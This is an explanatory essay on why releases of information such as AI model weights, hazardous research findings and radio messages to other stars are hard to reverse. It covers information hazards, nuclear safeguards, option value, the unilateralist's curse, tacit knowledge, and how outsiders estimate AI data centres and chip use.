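# Irreversible releases of information: model weights, hazardous findings and messages into space

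## What these acts are and what footprint monitoring looks for

Some acts change the world permanently although they move almost no matter. An AI company uploads the file that holds a trained model, and strangers download it. A scientist posts a paper that describes a dangerous finding. An astronomer points a radio dish at a nearby star and transmits a message for a few minutes. Each act takes little time and is very hard or impossible to undo. People have mostly discussed these cases separately, in AI policy, in the older debate about dangerous science and in the dispute over signalling to other civilisations. But the cases share a structure, and they raise the same problem for anyone who hopes to notice such an act before it happens.

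An *informational act* is an act whose lasting effect comes from information reaching new holders rather than from moving or changing matter. *Recall* means returning the world to a state in which no unauthorised party holds the information or can use it. If a company takes down a public link but one unauthorised person has kept a copy, the information has not been recalled, although the takedown may still help because fewer people will find the file. The *footprint* of an activity is the physical traces that an outsider can observe, such as buildings, power use, materials, heat or emissions. *Warning time* is the time between the first observable sign of an act and its completion. Neighbouring countries have years of warning when a shipyard builds a warship, but outsiders often see no sign of an upload until it is finished.

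### Information that can do harm

In *Information Hazards* (2011), the philosopher Nick Bostrom defines an information hazard as a risk that arises when people spread, or might spread, true information that may cause harm or enable someone to cause it. The definition excludes false information and commands, such as a dictator's order to invade, even when they cause harm.

Bostrom sorts these hazards partly by how the information is transferred, listing six modes. A school exam provides a simple example of the three that matter most for the acts above.

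- A *data hazard* comes from specific data. Someone posts the answer sheet the night before.
- An *idea hazard* comes from a general idea without the details. A pupil remarks that the teacher reuses old questions, and the rest of the class can work out what to do.
- An *attention hazard* comes from pointing at something already public. The old papers have stood on an open library shelf for years, until a notice on the door tells everyone which one to read.

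The distinctions matter because a precaution against one hazard may do nothing about another. An author who removes the details from a paper still releases the idea, and Bostrom notes that showing something is possible sometimes makes it more likely that somebody else will succeed in copying it. Information that is "already out there" can still be hazardous to repeat, because a person looking for ways to do harm faces a very long list of options, and pointing out the few potent ones shortens the search. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Bostrom's example is *Spycatcher*, a rather dull memoir by Peter Wright that became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

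Bostrom catalogues harms that knowledge can cause, but expressly declines to estimate how common or serious they are or to weigh them against the benefits of open knowledge. His typology therefore helps to sort cases but cannot show that any particular release was a mistake.

### Weights, findings and signals

*Model weights* are the numbers that make up an AI model. A language model turns text into numbers, multiplies and adds them through many layers, and turns the result back into text. The order of these operations is largely standard, and models of the same design differ in the weights they multiply by. The weights are random at first. During training, a program compares the model's output with a huge body of data, adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error, and repeats this until the model performs well. Training takes a great deal of computing power and produces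 a file containing the weights.

Anyone who has the file of a model's weights can load it into standard software on suitable computers and run the model, without the training data, the original data centre or the developer's consent. A developer who offers a model only as an online service can watch how customers use it, refuse requests and close accounts, but none of these controls apply to someone who holds the weights. The holder can also continue training the model on new examples, which changes the weights and therefore the model's behaviour. This has become more important because improvements in capability increasingly come from techniques that developers apply after the initial training, as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) find in *International AI Safety Report*. The weights are therefore a starting point for further development as well as a finished product. The largest models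 need expensive specialised chips to run, but a holder can rent those. An *open-weight model* is one whose weights anyone may download.

Published findings vary more. A paper may contain a complete set of data, or little more than a report that something works. How much a reader can do with it depends on *tacit knowledge*, the skill that people learn by practice and that documents do not fully capture. For example, nobody becomes a surgeon just by reading a textbook. Publishing a technique that requires much tacit knowledge therefore lets readers do less than the text alone would suggest.

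*METI*, short for messaging to extraterrestrial intelligence, means deliberately sending signals to possible civilisations elsewhere. The Russian radio astronomer Alexander Zaitsev coined the term in 2006 to distinguish it from SETI, the search for signals that others may have sent. Most senders use radio and concentrate it in a narrow beam. Engineers describe the beam's strength by its *EIRP*, or effective isotropic radiated power, which is the power a transmitter radiating equally in all directions would need to produce a signal as strong as the one received within the beam.

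In messaging extraterrestrial intelligence (METI), the content of the message may matter less than its arrival. A receiver who cannot decode the message still learns that somebody sent it, and from which direction. The attention hazard is the best fit among Bostrom's categories, because the message draws attention to a planet that a good enough telescope could already find. The signal travels at the speed of light, so nothing the sender does later can catch up with it.

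### How nuclear inspectors gain time

*Footprint monitoring* means detecting a forbidden activity from the resources it requires. Nuclear safeguards are the most developed example. A bomb design is information that a state can copy as easily as any other document, but making plutonium or highly enriched uranium requires reactors or enrichment plants, a supply of uranium, a lot of electricity and a trained workforce. Inspectors can therefore track the material rather than the design.

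That is what the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) does under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, by which most states have renounced nuclear weapons. In an account from the early 1980s, the IAEA explains that its safeguards mainly cover nuclear material, not facilities as such. Governments submit the designs of their plants, operators keep records and file reports, and inspectors check on site that the material matches the records. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*, the agency carried out more than 3,000 verification activities in the field that year, at over 1,300 nuclear facilities and other locations.

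This counting is meant to detect missing material in time. The standard agreement between the agency and a state sets the objective as the "timely detection of diversion of significant quantities of nuclear material", as quoted in *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection* from the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center (NPEC), an American research group critical of current safeguards. An IAEA glossary defines the technical terms. A *significant quantity* is roughly the amount of material for which the agency cannot rule out that someone could make an explosive device, allowing for losses in the process. *Detection time* is the longest period that may pass between the diversion of material and its discovery by inspectors. According to Roberts's *Can IAEA Safeguards Work If Nuclear Power Grows*, the agency has set its goals by asking whether it can detect the loss of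 a significant quantity within the minimum time needed to make a bomb.

This comes down to a simple inequality. Let *C* be the time a state needs to turn diverted material into a weapon, *D* the time inspectors need to notice the diversion, and *R* the time other governments need to respond. Monitoring can prevent the weapon only if

*D* + *R* < *C*.

A long production process makes *C* large, which leaves time for inspections, diplomacy and sanctions. Even a state that openly leaves the treaty must give three months' notice.

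The inequality can fail within the nuclear field. If a state already has plutonium or highly enriched uranium in metal form, little work remains. NPEC (2025) and the IAEA both estimate the conversion time at seven to ten days. NPEC puts the IAEA's detection goal for the same material at one month, and concludes that timely detection is not possible. Inspectors who met that goal exactly could still be about three weeks late, before any response had begun.

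Sources disagree about how well the system works in the cases it was designed for. The US Department of Energy (2021) credits safeguards with deterring weapons programmes and giving early warning of them. Roberts sees little evidence that the IAEA has actually prevented a diversion in time. Both may be right, because if fear of discovery stops a state from attempting a diversion, there is no case to count. The IAEA itself gave detection a modest role in its early account, writing that safeguards were mainly valuable because they let a country show others that it was keeping its word, and that deterrence was secondary.

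Footprint monitoring assumes that the dangerous step is itself large or slow. This is true of enrichment, mostly false of metal already in a vault, and false of nearly every informational act, because most of the work has already been done. Training a model may fill a data centre for months, and an outsider may well notice, but the data centre looks the same on the day before its owner uploads the weights as on the day after. A radio telescope looks much the same whether it is probing an asteroid by radar or sending a message to a star. A monitor can learn from the footprint who has the means to act, which is useful but falls well short of a warning that they are about to do so. How far short depends on file sizes, transfer times and transmitter power.

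### The long reflection

The gap matters most to people who hope that humanity will postpone its largest decisions. The philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill developed the idea of the *long reflection*, a proposed period in which humanity avoids irreversible steps while it works out what it should do with the future. In 80,000 Hours' *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity's potential futures*, a 2020 interview, Ord describes a strategy in three phases. Humanity first reaches existential security, where the risk of losing its long-term potential is low and stays low. Next, it reflects for as long as it needs to on the best use of that potential, and only then does it act on the answer. Ord puts reflection before action because some of the choices may be irreversible. In a passage from his book *The Precipice*, which *For A Deep Reflection* reproduces, he writes that a secure humanity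 could "take our time to reflect upon what we truly desire".

MacAskill begins with the fact that Aristotle, a serious and gifted moral thinker, defended slavery. In 2018 interviews collected in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), he infers that people today probably hold views that later generations will find as appalling. He imagines a long reflection in which perhaps ten billion people debate for 10,000 years before anyone commits civilisation to one path, and in another interview he suggests a million years. In extracts from his later book, which the economist Robin Hanson discusses in *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he suggests a more modest period of many centuries and says that locking in values and spreading across the stars should wait. In Forethought's *Viatopia* (2026), he treats the long reflection as one version of a more general aim, a society that is on track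 for a very good future without yet knowing what that future is.

Both philosophers would restrain only major steps that nobody can reverse, so ordinary life could continue, and most leaked files would not count as such steps. But the restraint has to hold everywhere and for the whole period. Ord's arithmetic in *What is existential security* shows how demanding this is. At a constant risk of 1% per century, humanity would last 100 centuries on average before a catastrophe. If the chance that someone takes a forbidden irreversible step were also 1% per century, the probability of completing a 10,000-year reflection without one would be 0.99^100, or about 37%. A thousand groups acting independently would produce roughly that 1% rate if each had a 1 in 100,000 chance per century of taking such a step.

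Ord's remedy is to keep reducing the risk. If it starts at 1% per century and each century's risk is a tenth lower than the last, the chance of never suffering the catastrophe is about 90%. But people reduce a risk by noticing attempts, stopping them and learning from near misses, and an act without warning time gives them few chances to do so. The fleet of settlers that MacAskill's example brings to mind would presumably take years to build in plain sight of anyone who objected, whereas a radio message to the same star would give them no such warning. Unseen acts also reduce trust among the parties who hold back, because none of them can show the others that it has kept the agreement. The IAEA counted that assurance as the main product of its inspections.

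Hanson doubts the project on broader grounds. In the excerpts in *Robin Hanson on the Long Reflection*, he argues that small changes nobody forbids add up, within decades, to changes too deep to reverse without unacceptable losses. Preventing this for centuries, he argues, would take far stronger and more intrusive global coordination than preventing a few exceptional disasters. He also warns that a central power able to enforce the pause might freeze the world's values. This second objection is stronger for informational acts, because an enforcer who cannot rely on monitoring industrial plants and materials has to watch people and their communications instead.

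How much such an enforcer could still learn from physical traces depends on where the bulk of each act lies.

| Act | What is released | What makes it permanent | What was large beforehand | What is small at the moment of release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uploading model weights | The numbers that make up a trained model | Every copy is complete and can produce more copies | The training run, with its data centre, chips and power supply | A file transfer over an ordinary network |
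| Posting a dangerous finding | Data, a method, or the news that something is possible | Readers keep copies, and cannot unlearn the idea | Often a laboratory and years of work; sometimes only a desk | A document of a few pages |
| Transmitting to another star | A signal that reveals a sender and a direction | Nothing can overtake a signal moving at the speed of light | The dish and its transmitter | A few minutes of use, on equipment that also has ordinary purposes |

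## Why released information cannot be recalled: the theoretical arguments

Uploaded weights, published findings and radio signals usually cannot be taken back, but for different reasons. Weights remain available in copies of the file. People remember a published finding, and others can rediscover it from the same facts. A radio signal cannot be recalled because nothing sent later can overtake it.

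Copying a file costs almost nothing, and nobody can verify that every copy has been deleted. Inspectors who count plutonium can notice when some is missing, but a thief who copies a file leaves the original in place. Deletion is just as hard to check, because someone who promises to erase a file can hand over an empty disk without proving that no other copy exists.

Knowledge is harder still to delete. Readers will remember what they read even if a court orders the publisher to pulp the journal, and if they all forgot, someone else could repeat the work. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) gives the example of the physicist Joseph Rotblat, who noticed in 1939 that splitting uranium could set off a chain reaction and an explosion of unprecedented power. Rotblat at first resolved to tell nobody. He assumed that scientists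 elsewhere were doing similar experiments and could release the same information, and he was right. Silence in such a case delays the release, sometimes only briefly. For example, others have since rediscovered circuit designs that Google withheld.

A country that expects its military discoveries to leak might try to stay ahead by making new ones. Bostrom points out that leaks may speed up as the gap between the leader and its rivals widens. Faster research would then leave the lead unchanged and bring both sides sooner to more destructive weapons.

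If the senders of a radio message regret it after a week, they can transmit a second one asking the receivers to ignore the first, but it will arrive a week after the first. Of the three kinds of release, a radio signal is the most permanent, because its permanence does not depend on anyone's behaviour. But a signal weakens as it spreads and does not copy itself, so nobody may ever receive it.

### The arithmetic of deleting copies

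Suppose that *N* copies of a file exist, and that a clean-up destroys each one with probability *p*, independently of the others. The probability that it destroys them all is

*p*^*N*.

With *p* = 0.99 and *N* = 1,000, the chance of destroying every copy is about 0.00004, or one in 23,000. On average, the clean-up would miss ten copies. To have an even chance of destroying them all, it would need to destroy each copy with probability 0.9993. With *p* still at 0.99, the chance of complete success is 90% for 10 copies and 37% for 100. A rough takedown within minutes, while there are few copies, can therefore have a much better chance of success than a far more thorough one a week later.

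Assuming independence can make recall look either harder or easier than it is. If ten hosting companies each hold a hundred of the thousand copies, and each deletes either all of its copies or none, then only ten separate events matter and the chance of success is back to 90%. Recall is therefore more feasible than the simple formula suggests when a few organisations control most of the copies.

But coordination does not help with a holder who refuses to cooperate. The chance of destroying every copy can never exceed the chance of destroying the copy that is hardest to destroy. Suppose a clean-up has a 99.9% chance of destroying each of 999 copies, but only a 10% chance of finding one more on a drive that a collector has hidden. The average chance of destruction per copy is above 99.8%, but the chance of destroying all 1,000 is at most 10%, and under 4% if the events are independent. People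 who badly want a file take the most trouble to keep it, so this example is probably more realistic than one in which every copy is equally easy to destroy.

In practice, nobody knows how many copies exist. A search that finds and destroys 1,000 copies looks the same to the searchers whether 1,000 existed or 1,001. Even if a recall succeeded, the information's owner could not confirm it.

Copies that survive a clean-up can also multiply. In a simple model, holders duplicate each remaining copy at an average rate *b* and lose or delete it at a rate *d*. If *b* is larger than *d*, the chance that *n* surviving copies and all their descendants eventually disappear is (*d*/*b*)^*n*, a standard result for birth–death processes. When people copy the file twice as often as they lose it, that chance is one in two for a single surviving copy and about one in a thousand for the ten copies left after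 a 99% clean-up of 1,000. If people lose copies faster than they make them, the file eventually disappears without any clean-up, so the common claim that whatever goes online stays there forever is too strong for files that nobody wants.

### What waiting is worth

Permanence alone is a poor reason to avoid an act. Sunstein (2008) observes in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* that any loss is in a sense irreversible because time runs one way, and that the idea remains poorly defined. Economists use a narrower definition, under which an act is irreversible if it removes choices that would otherwise remain open. They measure the loss by the value of those choices.

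This approach began with two articles from 1974. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* studied whether to develop land or preserve it. Henry's *Investment decisions under uncertainty* considered a ring road around Paris that would destroy public forests. Henry proved that planners who replace uncertain outcomes with average ones make irreversible decisions too often, even if they are indifferent to risk.

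The same reasoning applies to a release. Suppose a release yields a benefit of 1 in each of two periods if it is safe, but has a 0.1 probability of causing a loss of 15 in the second period. Someone who waits gets nothing in the first period, but learns whether release is safe before the second begins.

| Choice | Period one | Period two if safe (probability 0.9) | Period two if harmful (probability 0.1) | Expected total |
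|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release now, permanently | 1 | 1 | −15 | 0.4 |
| Wait, then release only if safe | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |
| Release now, withdraw if harmful | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1.9 |

Waiting is better than a permanent release by 0.5, but if the release could be withdrawn, releasing now would be the best option, at 1.9. The odds of harm are the same in every row, so the decision changes only because of whether the release can be withdrawn.

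Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, gives the general formula. The value of keeping the choice open is

E[max(hold back, release)] − max(E[hold back], E[release]),

where E stands for the expected value, here of the second period's outcome. The first term is what a person gets on average by choosing after learning the facts, and the second is what the same person gets by choosing on averages alone. The difference is never negative, because someone who knows the facts can always make the choice that the averages would have recommended. In the example, choosing afterwards yields 0.9. On averages alone, releasing in period two would yield 0.9 − 1.5 = −0.6, so it would be better to hold back and get 0. The open choice is worth 0.9.

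That figure is larger than the 0.5 net advantage of waiting. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, correct another economist for confusing the two. The value of keeping the choice open cannot be negative, but the net advantage of waiting can be, because waiting gives up the first period's benefit. In the example, waiting is better only if the expected harm exceeds the forgone benefit of 1. If the harm were 8 instead of 15, releasing now would be worth 1.1 and waiting would still be worth 0.9. Arrow and Fisher allowed for such cases from the start and never claimed that irreversibility alone rules out an action.

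The result also depends on learning something in the meantime. The OECD's *Quasi-option value* states that delay gains nothing if it cannot resolve the ignorance. In the example, someone who learned nothing by the second period would get 0 from waiting and 0.4 from releasing at once. Suppose instead that a safety review catches a share *s* of the harmful cases and raises no false alarms. Waiting is then worth 0.9 − 1.5(1 − *s*) as long as this is positive, and it beats immediate release only if the review catches more than two thirds of the harmful cases. This condition is hard to meet for messages to other stars, since postponing one for a century improves the decision only if people learn something relevant in that century, for example by listening.

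Some facts may come to light only through release. Fisher and Hanemann call this *dependent learning* and agree that it strengthens the case for taking at least a small step. Their example is offshore oil in California, where a company has to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil. They think such cases are less common than critics suppose, since separate research can usually reveal environmental damage in advance. The argument is stronger for AI models, because thousands of strangers will try things that a developer's own testers did not think of. But a developer can learn from strangers through an online service and still switch the model off, which is not possible with a message to a star. If such a service delivered half of the first period's benefit and exposed any danger before the weights were released, its expected total in the numerical example would be 1.4.

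The size of the effect outside worked examples remains uncertain. The OECD chapter reports that Bulte and colleagues (2002), who studied tropical forests in Costa Rica, found that uncertainty justified more conservation, but that ordinary questions about the forest's value mattered considerably more. Corrigan and colleagues (2008) surveyed 158 people about improving water quality at a lake in Iowa. The chance to wait a year and learn more accounted for over 75% of what respondents would pay on average. Both studies concern places, so they are weak evidence about the size of the effect for a file or a paper. Economists have also shown that the theoretical result holds for all-or-nothing choices but can fail when people can choose how much to do. The forum post *Adding important nuances to preserve option value arguments* points out that an opportunity may also close while the decision-maker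 waits.

People who favour release often add that someone else will do it anyway. Suppose that another party does so with probability *q*, at the start of the first period. Waiting is then worth 0.4*q* + 0.9(1 − *q*), and its advantage over releasing now shrinks from 0.5 to

0.5(1 − *q*).

At *q* = 0.8 the advantage of waiting is 0.1. It reaches zero only if the other release is certain, so under these assumptions the objection weakens the case for waiting but never turns it into a case for release. The assumptions are that the other party releases the same thing at the same time and with the same effects, that the decision-maker cares about the total benefit and not about who gets the credit, and that waiting does not change *q*. If the decision-maker also loses 0.1 in reputation or revenue by waiting, release is better whenever *q* is above 0.8. The formula also understates the case for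 release by a developer who would be more careful than a rival. The assumption that waiting does not change *q* is the least plausible, because the others may be using the same argument, and if everyone releases only because they expect everyone else to, that expectation alone makes *q* equal to 1.

### When any one of many can act

Even people who all want the best outcome can release too much. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It arises when each member of a group can take a step that affects everyone, and each decides alone whether the step would do good. If the step is in fact harmful, it still goes ahead as soon as one member overestimates its value. With *N* members who each make that mistake independently with probability *p*, the chance that at least one acts is

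1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*.

If 20 actors each err 5% of the time, the chance that at least one errs is 64%, and with 100 actors it is over 99%. For any one of the 20, the chance that at least one of the other nineteen errs is 62%. This is the *q* in the objection about rivals, and it cuts the advantage of waiting in the earlier example from 0.5 to 0.19.

Information can be released too often even when no one is reckless or biased. Bostrom and colleagues assume that people are as likely to overestimate the value of a release as to underestimate it. Releases are still too frequent, because whoever has the most optimistic estimate decides for everyone. Auctions have the same structure. Armstrong (2016), in *Response to the Unilateralist’s Curse*, notes that the winner of an auction may have paid too much, since every other bidder valued the item less.

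The curse also affects steps that people can undo, but it does less harm there because the result is only wasted effort, either in reversing the mistake or in opponents repeatedly undoing each other's work. When a step is irreversible, a single error is enough to cause lasting harm. The clearest failure that Bostrom and colleagues cite is the introduction of wild rabbits to Australia. Many people could have brought them, and in 1859 one landowner, Thomas Austin, imported a dozen or two to shoot. He expected that a few could do little harm, but rabbits multiply, as files do when people copy them.

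The 64% figure again assumes that the researchers err independently. Researchers who read the same papers and talk to one another tend to make the same mistakes. If all twenty erred together or not at all, the chance of a wrongful release would be 5%. The chance for any real group is probably between these two figures, but nobody has measured it.

Bostrom and colleagues propose a *principle of conformity*, under which people in this position should reduce their willingness to act alone by enough to cancel the group's bias. They describe three ways to follow it.

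The first is to share evidence and reasoning before anyone acts. But talking takes time, the actors may not know who the others are, and well-informed people can still disagree. When the information is hazardous, sharing the evidence may itself be the release in dispute.

Actors who cannot communicate can still correct for the curse on their own. Each should ask what the step is probably worth if everyone else has decided against it, because only then does their own decision make a difference. In an example from Bostrom and colleagues, the true values of possible steps vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, and each actor's estimate has an error with the same standard deviation. A lone actor should go ahead on any estimate above zero. The best threshold rises to 0.54 with two actors and to 1 with four. Few people can do this calculation for a real decision, where the value is not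 a single number and the size of the group is a guess.

The remaining approach restricts what actors do without trying to change their opinions. Actors defer to a law, an institution or a majority vote, or at least imagine how a vote would go. If the twenty actors voted and obeyed the result, a wrongful release would require at least eleven of them to err, which has about one chance in two billion if the errors are independent. Requiring unanimity would be too strict, because any one member could block a beneficial release, and with the same 5% error rate at least one of the twenty would wrongly do so 64% of the time.

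A vote limited to those able to act excludes people who never built the capability because they thought it dangerous, and the many others the release would affect. National laws do not settle international cases, because the most permissive country then decides for everyone. A vote also fails if some actors ignore it. If three of the twenty do, the chance of a wrongful release is 14%, and the other seventeen cannot step in if they have little or no warning.

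The strongest objection, which Bostrom and colleagues raise themselves, is that much progress began with people who defied their contemporaries. Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers on the Vietnam War, would presumably have lost a vote among the officials with access to them. This is the main argument of the essay *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good*. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that past societies were often too deferential, so the curse partly corrected an opposite bias. A third reply is that counting past successes can favor the wrong policy. In the example above, nine releases out of ten do no harm, yet waiting is the better policy because the tenth does so much harm. The historical record is good evidence about acts whose worst outcome was an embarrassed government, but much weaker evidence about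 acts with rare and very large harms.

### Whether knowledge can die out

All of these arguments assume that released knowledge stays usable. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi challenged that assumption for nuclear weapons, where most people are surest of it, in a 1995 article that MacKenzie reprinted in *Knowing Machines* (1996). They argue that people could partly uninvent the atomic bomb if they stopped making bombs for long enough, despite the familiar saying that nobody can uninvent it.

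They start by distinguishing explicit from tacit knowledge. *Explicit knowledge* can be put into words or symbols, so people can store and copy it without meeting one another. Once it has spread widely, only a social catastrophe could destroy it. *Tacit knowledge* passes from person to person through practice. If a skill goes unused for, say, two generations, the last people who have it die without successors. Documents would survive, but by definition they never contained the tacit knowledge. A later generation would have to reinvent the skill, which might be no easier than it was the first time.

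They offer three kinds of evidence that nuclear weapons depend on such skill. One is the history of Los Alamos, the American wartime laboratory. The physicists thought that designing the bomb would be simple once they had the material. Robert Oppenheimer, who later directed the laboratory, guessed that about six people could solve the theoretical problems, and an early plan provided for a total staff of 43. Less than three years later, the laboratory had around 3,000 technical staff, many of them working on practical engineering that nobody had foreseen.

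MacKenzie and Spinardi also interviewed nearly fifty current and retired members of the American weapons laboratories. By the late 1980s the designers had decades of test results and computer programs of up to a million lines, but they insisted that the programs left out important physics and that experienced people had to judge when to trust the output. A newcomer with a suitable degree took five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. One designer had tried to write all this knowledge down in a classified textbook and had given up. The United States had about fifty good designers at the time, down from a peak of eighty in the mid-1970s. The decline continued, and according to Slate's *When Knowledge Is an Endangered Thing*, the head of the US nuclear security agency told reporters in 2005 that one bus could carry everyone still at the laboratories who had taken a weapon from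 concept to service.

MacKenzie and Spinardi admit that the designers they interviewed were resisting a ban on nuclear tests and had strong reason to say that computers could not replace them. The designers also worked on highly refined weapons, and simpler ones demand less judgement.

Attempts to copy the bomb are therefore a better test. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave Soviet intelligence a detailed description of the American design. Even with that description and Stalin's full support, the Soviet team took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Americans had needed to invent it. The team's leader later said that his staff had to repeat all the same calculations and experiments. Britain took five years, although it had scientists who had worked at Los Alamos. Iraq spent heavily on foreign equipment from the 1970s on, but lacked skilled people and had no finished design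 by 1991.

These delays overstate the role of skill, because the Soviet Union and Britain also had to build an industry to produce the material, and an Israeli air raid in 1981 wrecked the reactor that Iraq may have been counting on. The first test explosion of every country after the United States also seems to have succeeded, which is evidence against the view that only direct teaching can pass on the craft. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes similar evidence from the 1960s, when the Livermore laboratory in the United States asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a bomb from public sources, and they succeeded. However, they never had to build it, and much of the tacit knowledge that MacKenzie and Spinardi describe concerns building a bomb.

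MacKenzie and Spinardi qualify their conclusion. Everyone would still know that such weapons are possible, which would spare anyone trying to rebuild them much doubt and wasted effort. Related industries would keep some of the skills alive, and a crude device might need less expertise than any national programme has used. In their newspaper summary, *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, they say that nothing in their research rules out a crude device made fairly quickly by people who take short cuts. Ritchie (2023) goes further in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, arguing that lasting disarmament means unmaking a whole system of materials, skills, institutions and meanings, with the erosion of tacit knowledge as only one part.

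Uninvention in this sense is a slow loss of the ability to use information. It requires decades of worldwide abstention, so an author who regrets a paper cannot bring it about. But the argument does show that the delay between publishing a finding and being able to use it can last for years, depending on the finding. Even trained readers may need months of failed attempts to carry out a difficult laboratory procedure. A mathematical proof or a flaw in a widely used program requires much less practical skill, so a competent reader can use it almost at once. When a finding is hard to use without tacit knowledge, the need for that knowledge acts as what MacKenzie and Spinardi call friction, slowing the finding's use and giving others time to notice and respond.

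The need for tacit knowledge gives model weights almost no protection. Training a leading model takes a great deal of tacit skill, but the skills needed to run one are common and in daily use. Someone who has the weights does not need to repeat the developer's work, whereas the Soviet team had to repeat the work of Los Alamos. Weights also fit badly into the distinction between explicit and tacit knowledge. In 1995 MacKenzie and Spinardi could treat tacit knowledge as a major obstacle to building human skill into machines. A trained model now performs many skills that nobody has managed to write down as instructions. Such skills used to be lost when the people who had them died, but a model's weights store them in a file that anyone can copy without meeting its makers.

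Their argument still applies to building the next model. Someone who obtains a model's weights does not also get the team that trained it or the team's experience of what goes wrong in large training runs. If the holder cannot build a successor, the copied model falls further behind the best ones every year. But it remains as capable as it was on release, and it can still do the same harm except where defences have improved.

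## What a monitor could measure before a release: the calculations

Nearly all of a leading AI model's footprint comes from producing it rather than releasing it. We can calculate the difference from published figures for chips, power and file sizes.

### Training a model compared with sending it

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, lists the training of Grok 4 as the largest publicly known training run. Elon Musk's company xAI released this language model in July 2025. Epoch estimates that the training took 246 million hours on H100s, the Nvidia chips commonly used as a unit of computing. An H100 draws at most 700 watts. Epoch multiplies this by 2.03 for the surrounding hardware, by 1.2 for cooling and power conversion, and by 0.75 because chips in training average about three quarters of their maximum power. The result is about 1.28 kilowatts per chip, or about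 310 gigawatt-hours for the whole run. The run cost about $490 million in total.

xAI trained Grok 4 at its Colossus 1 data centre in Memphis, which according to Epoch AI held the equivalent of about 200,000 H100s from February 2025. If the run used the whole site, it lasted 1,230 hours, or 51 days, and drew about 250 megawatts on average. With half the site, it would have lasted 102 days and drawn 125 megawatts. The chip-hour estimate rests on vague company statements and could be well off, but even a tenfold error would hardly matter for what follows.

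The time needed to send the result is easier to calculate. If a model has *P* parameters (the individual numbers among its weights), each stored in *b* bytes, and the line carries *r* bits per second, sending the file takes

8*Pb*/*r* seconds.

A trillion parameters at one byte each make one terabyte, which fits on a drive the size of a matchbox. At one gigabit per second, a speed that many households can buy, the transfer takes 8,000 seconds, or about 2.2 hours.

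The download size of Kimi K2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, agrees with this estimate. The model has a trillion parameters, stored in an 8-bit format at one byte each, and the programmer Simon Willison (2025) reports in *moonshotai/Kimi-K2-Instruct* that the download is 958.52 gigabytes. The one-byte rule gives too high a figure for Kimi K2's much larger successor, Kimi K3. Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3* lists 2.8 trillion parameters, mostly in a 4-bit format, and Willison (2026) gives the file size in *moonshotai/Kimi-K3* as 1.56 terabytes, or 0.56 bytes per parameter. Sending that file over the same line would take about three and a half hours.

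The table adds a research paper of three megabytes and assumes that the sending computer draws 500 watts.

| | Training Grok 4 | Sending one terabyte of weights | Sending a paper |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | About 200,000 chips | One computer, one line | One computer, one line |
| Duration | About 51 days | 2.2 hours | 0.02 seconds |
| Average power | About 250 megawatts | 500 watts | 500 watts |
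| Energy | 310 gigawatt-hours | 1.1 kilowatt-hours | A few thousandths of a watt-hour |

Training took about 280 million times as much energy as sending the weights would. The recipient would also need little hardware or power to run the model. Barnett (2026) notes in *The Closing Window* that a frontier model may need 10,000 or 100,000 chips to train but only a few to run. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so two dozen can hold even Kimi K3. At 1.28 kilowatts each, they would draw about 30 kilowatts.

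### What outsiders can see of production

Epoch AI finds data centres through company announcements, news reports and databases, then studies satellite images and building permits. It estimates a site's power capacity from the visible cooling equipment or, more reliably, from the number and type of chips. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) reports that about 80% of these estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value, so a site estimated at 250 megawatts probably has between 180 and 350. The largest site in November 2026, the Anthropic-Amazon site at New Carlisle, had a capacity of about 1,037 megawatts, compared with San Diego's average use of about 800 megawatts.

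The method also works in countries that publish less. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) estimates a site in Inner Mongolia, China, at 170 megawatts and the equivalent of 81,000 H100 chips. By September 2026 the catalogue covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power at 86 sites, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*. Epoch AI is a private group working from open sources, so intelligence agencies presumably see more.

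Small sites are harder to detect. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) puts the limit of reliable satellite detection at about 10 megawatts, enough for some 10,000 H100s. A site that size needs cooling towers or big water-cooled chillers, which look odd on a building of 2,000 square metres. At 1 megawatt, the cooling units look like those on a hospital or a hotel, and at 100 kilowatts everything fits into a 12-metre container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single image classifier, which found every test site above that size and missed all four below it, so better methods may well lower the limit. Small sites are also harder to pick out from electricity records, because millions of commercial customers use 100 kilowatts, whereas perhaps 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide exceed 10 megawatts.

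Sales records fill part of the gap. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They think further work could trace many of the rest, leaving about a million unaccounted for. That is five times the number at Colossus 1 when it trained Grok 4. These chips may not all be in one place, and most probably have ordinary uses, but records alone cannot rule out a large hidden site. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, add that spreading training over many small clusters would make searches for big buildings less useful.

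Finding a site also doesn't show what its chips are doing. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (April 2026) argued that power readings alone could not distinguish AI training from climate simulation or financial modelling, and that nobody had published false-alarm rates. That autumn, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) published the first figures in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*. They measured the power draw of one chip and distinguished training from other work with 97% accuracy, on models that were not used to train their classifier.

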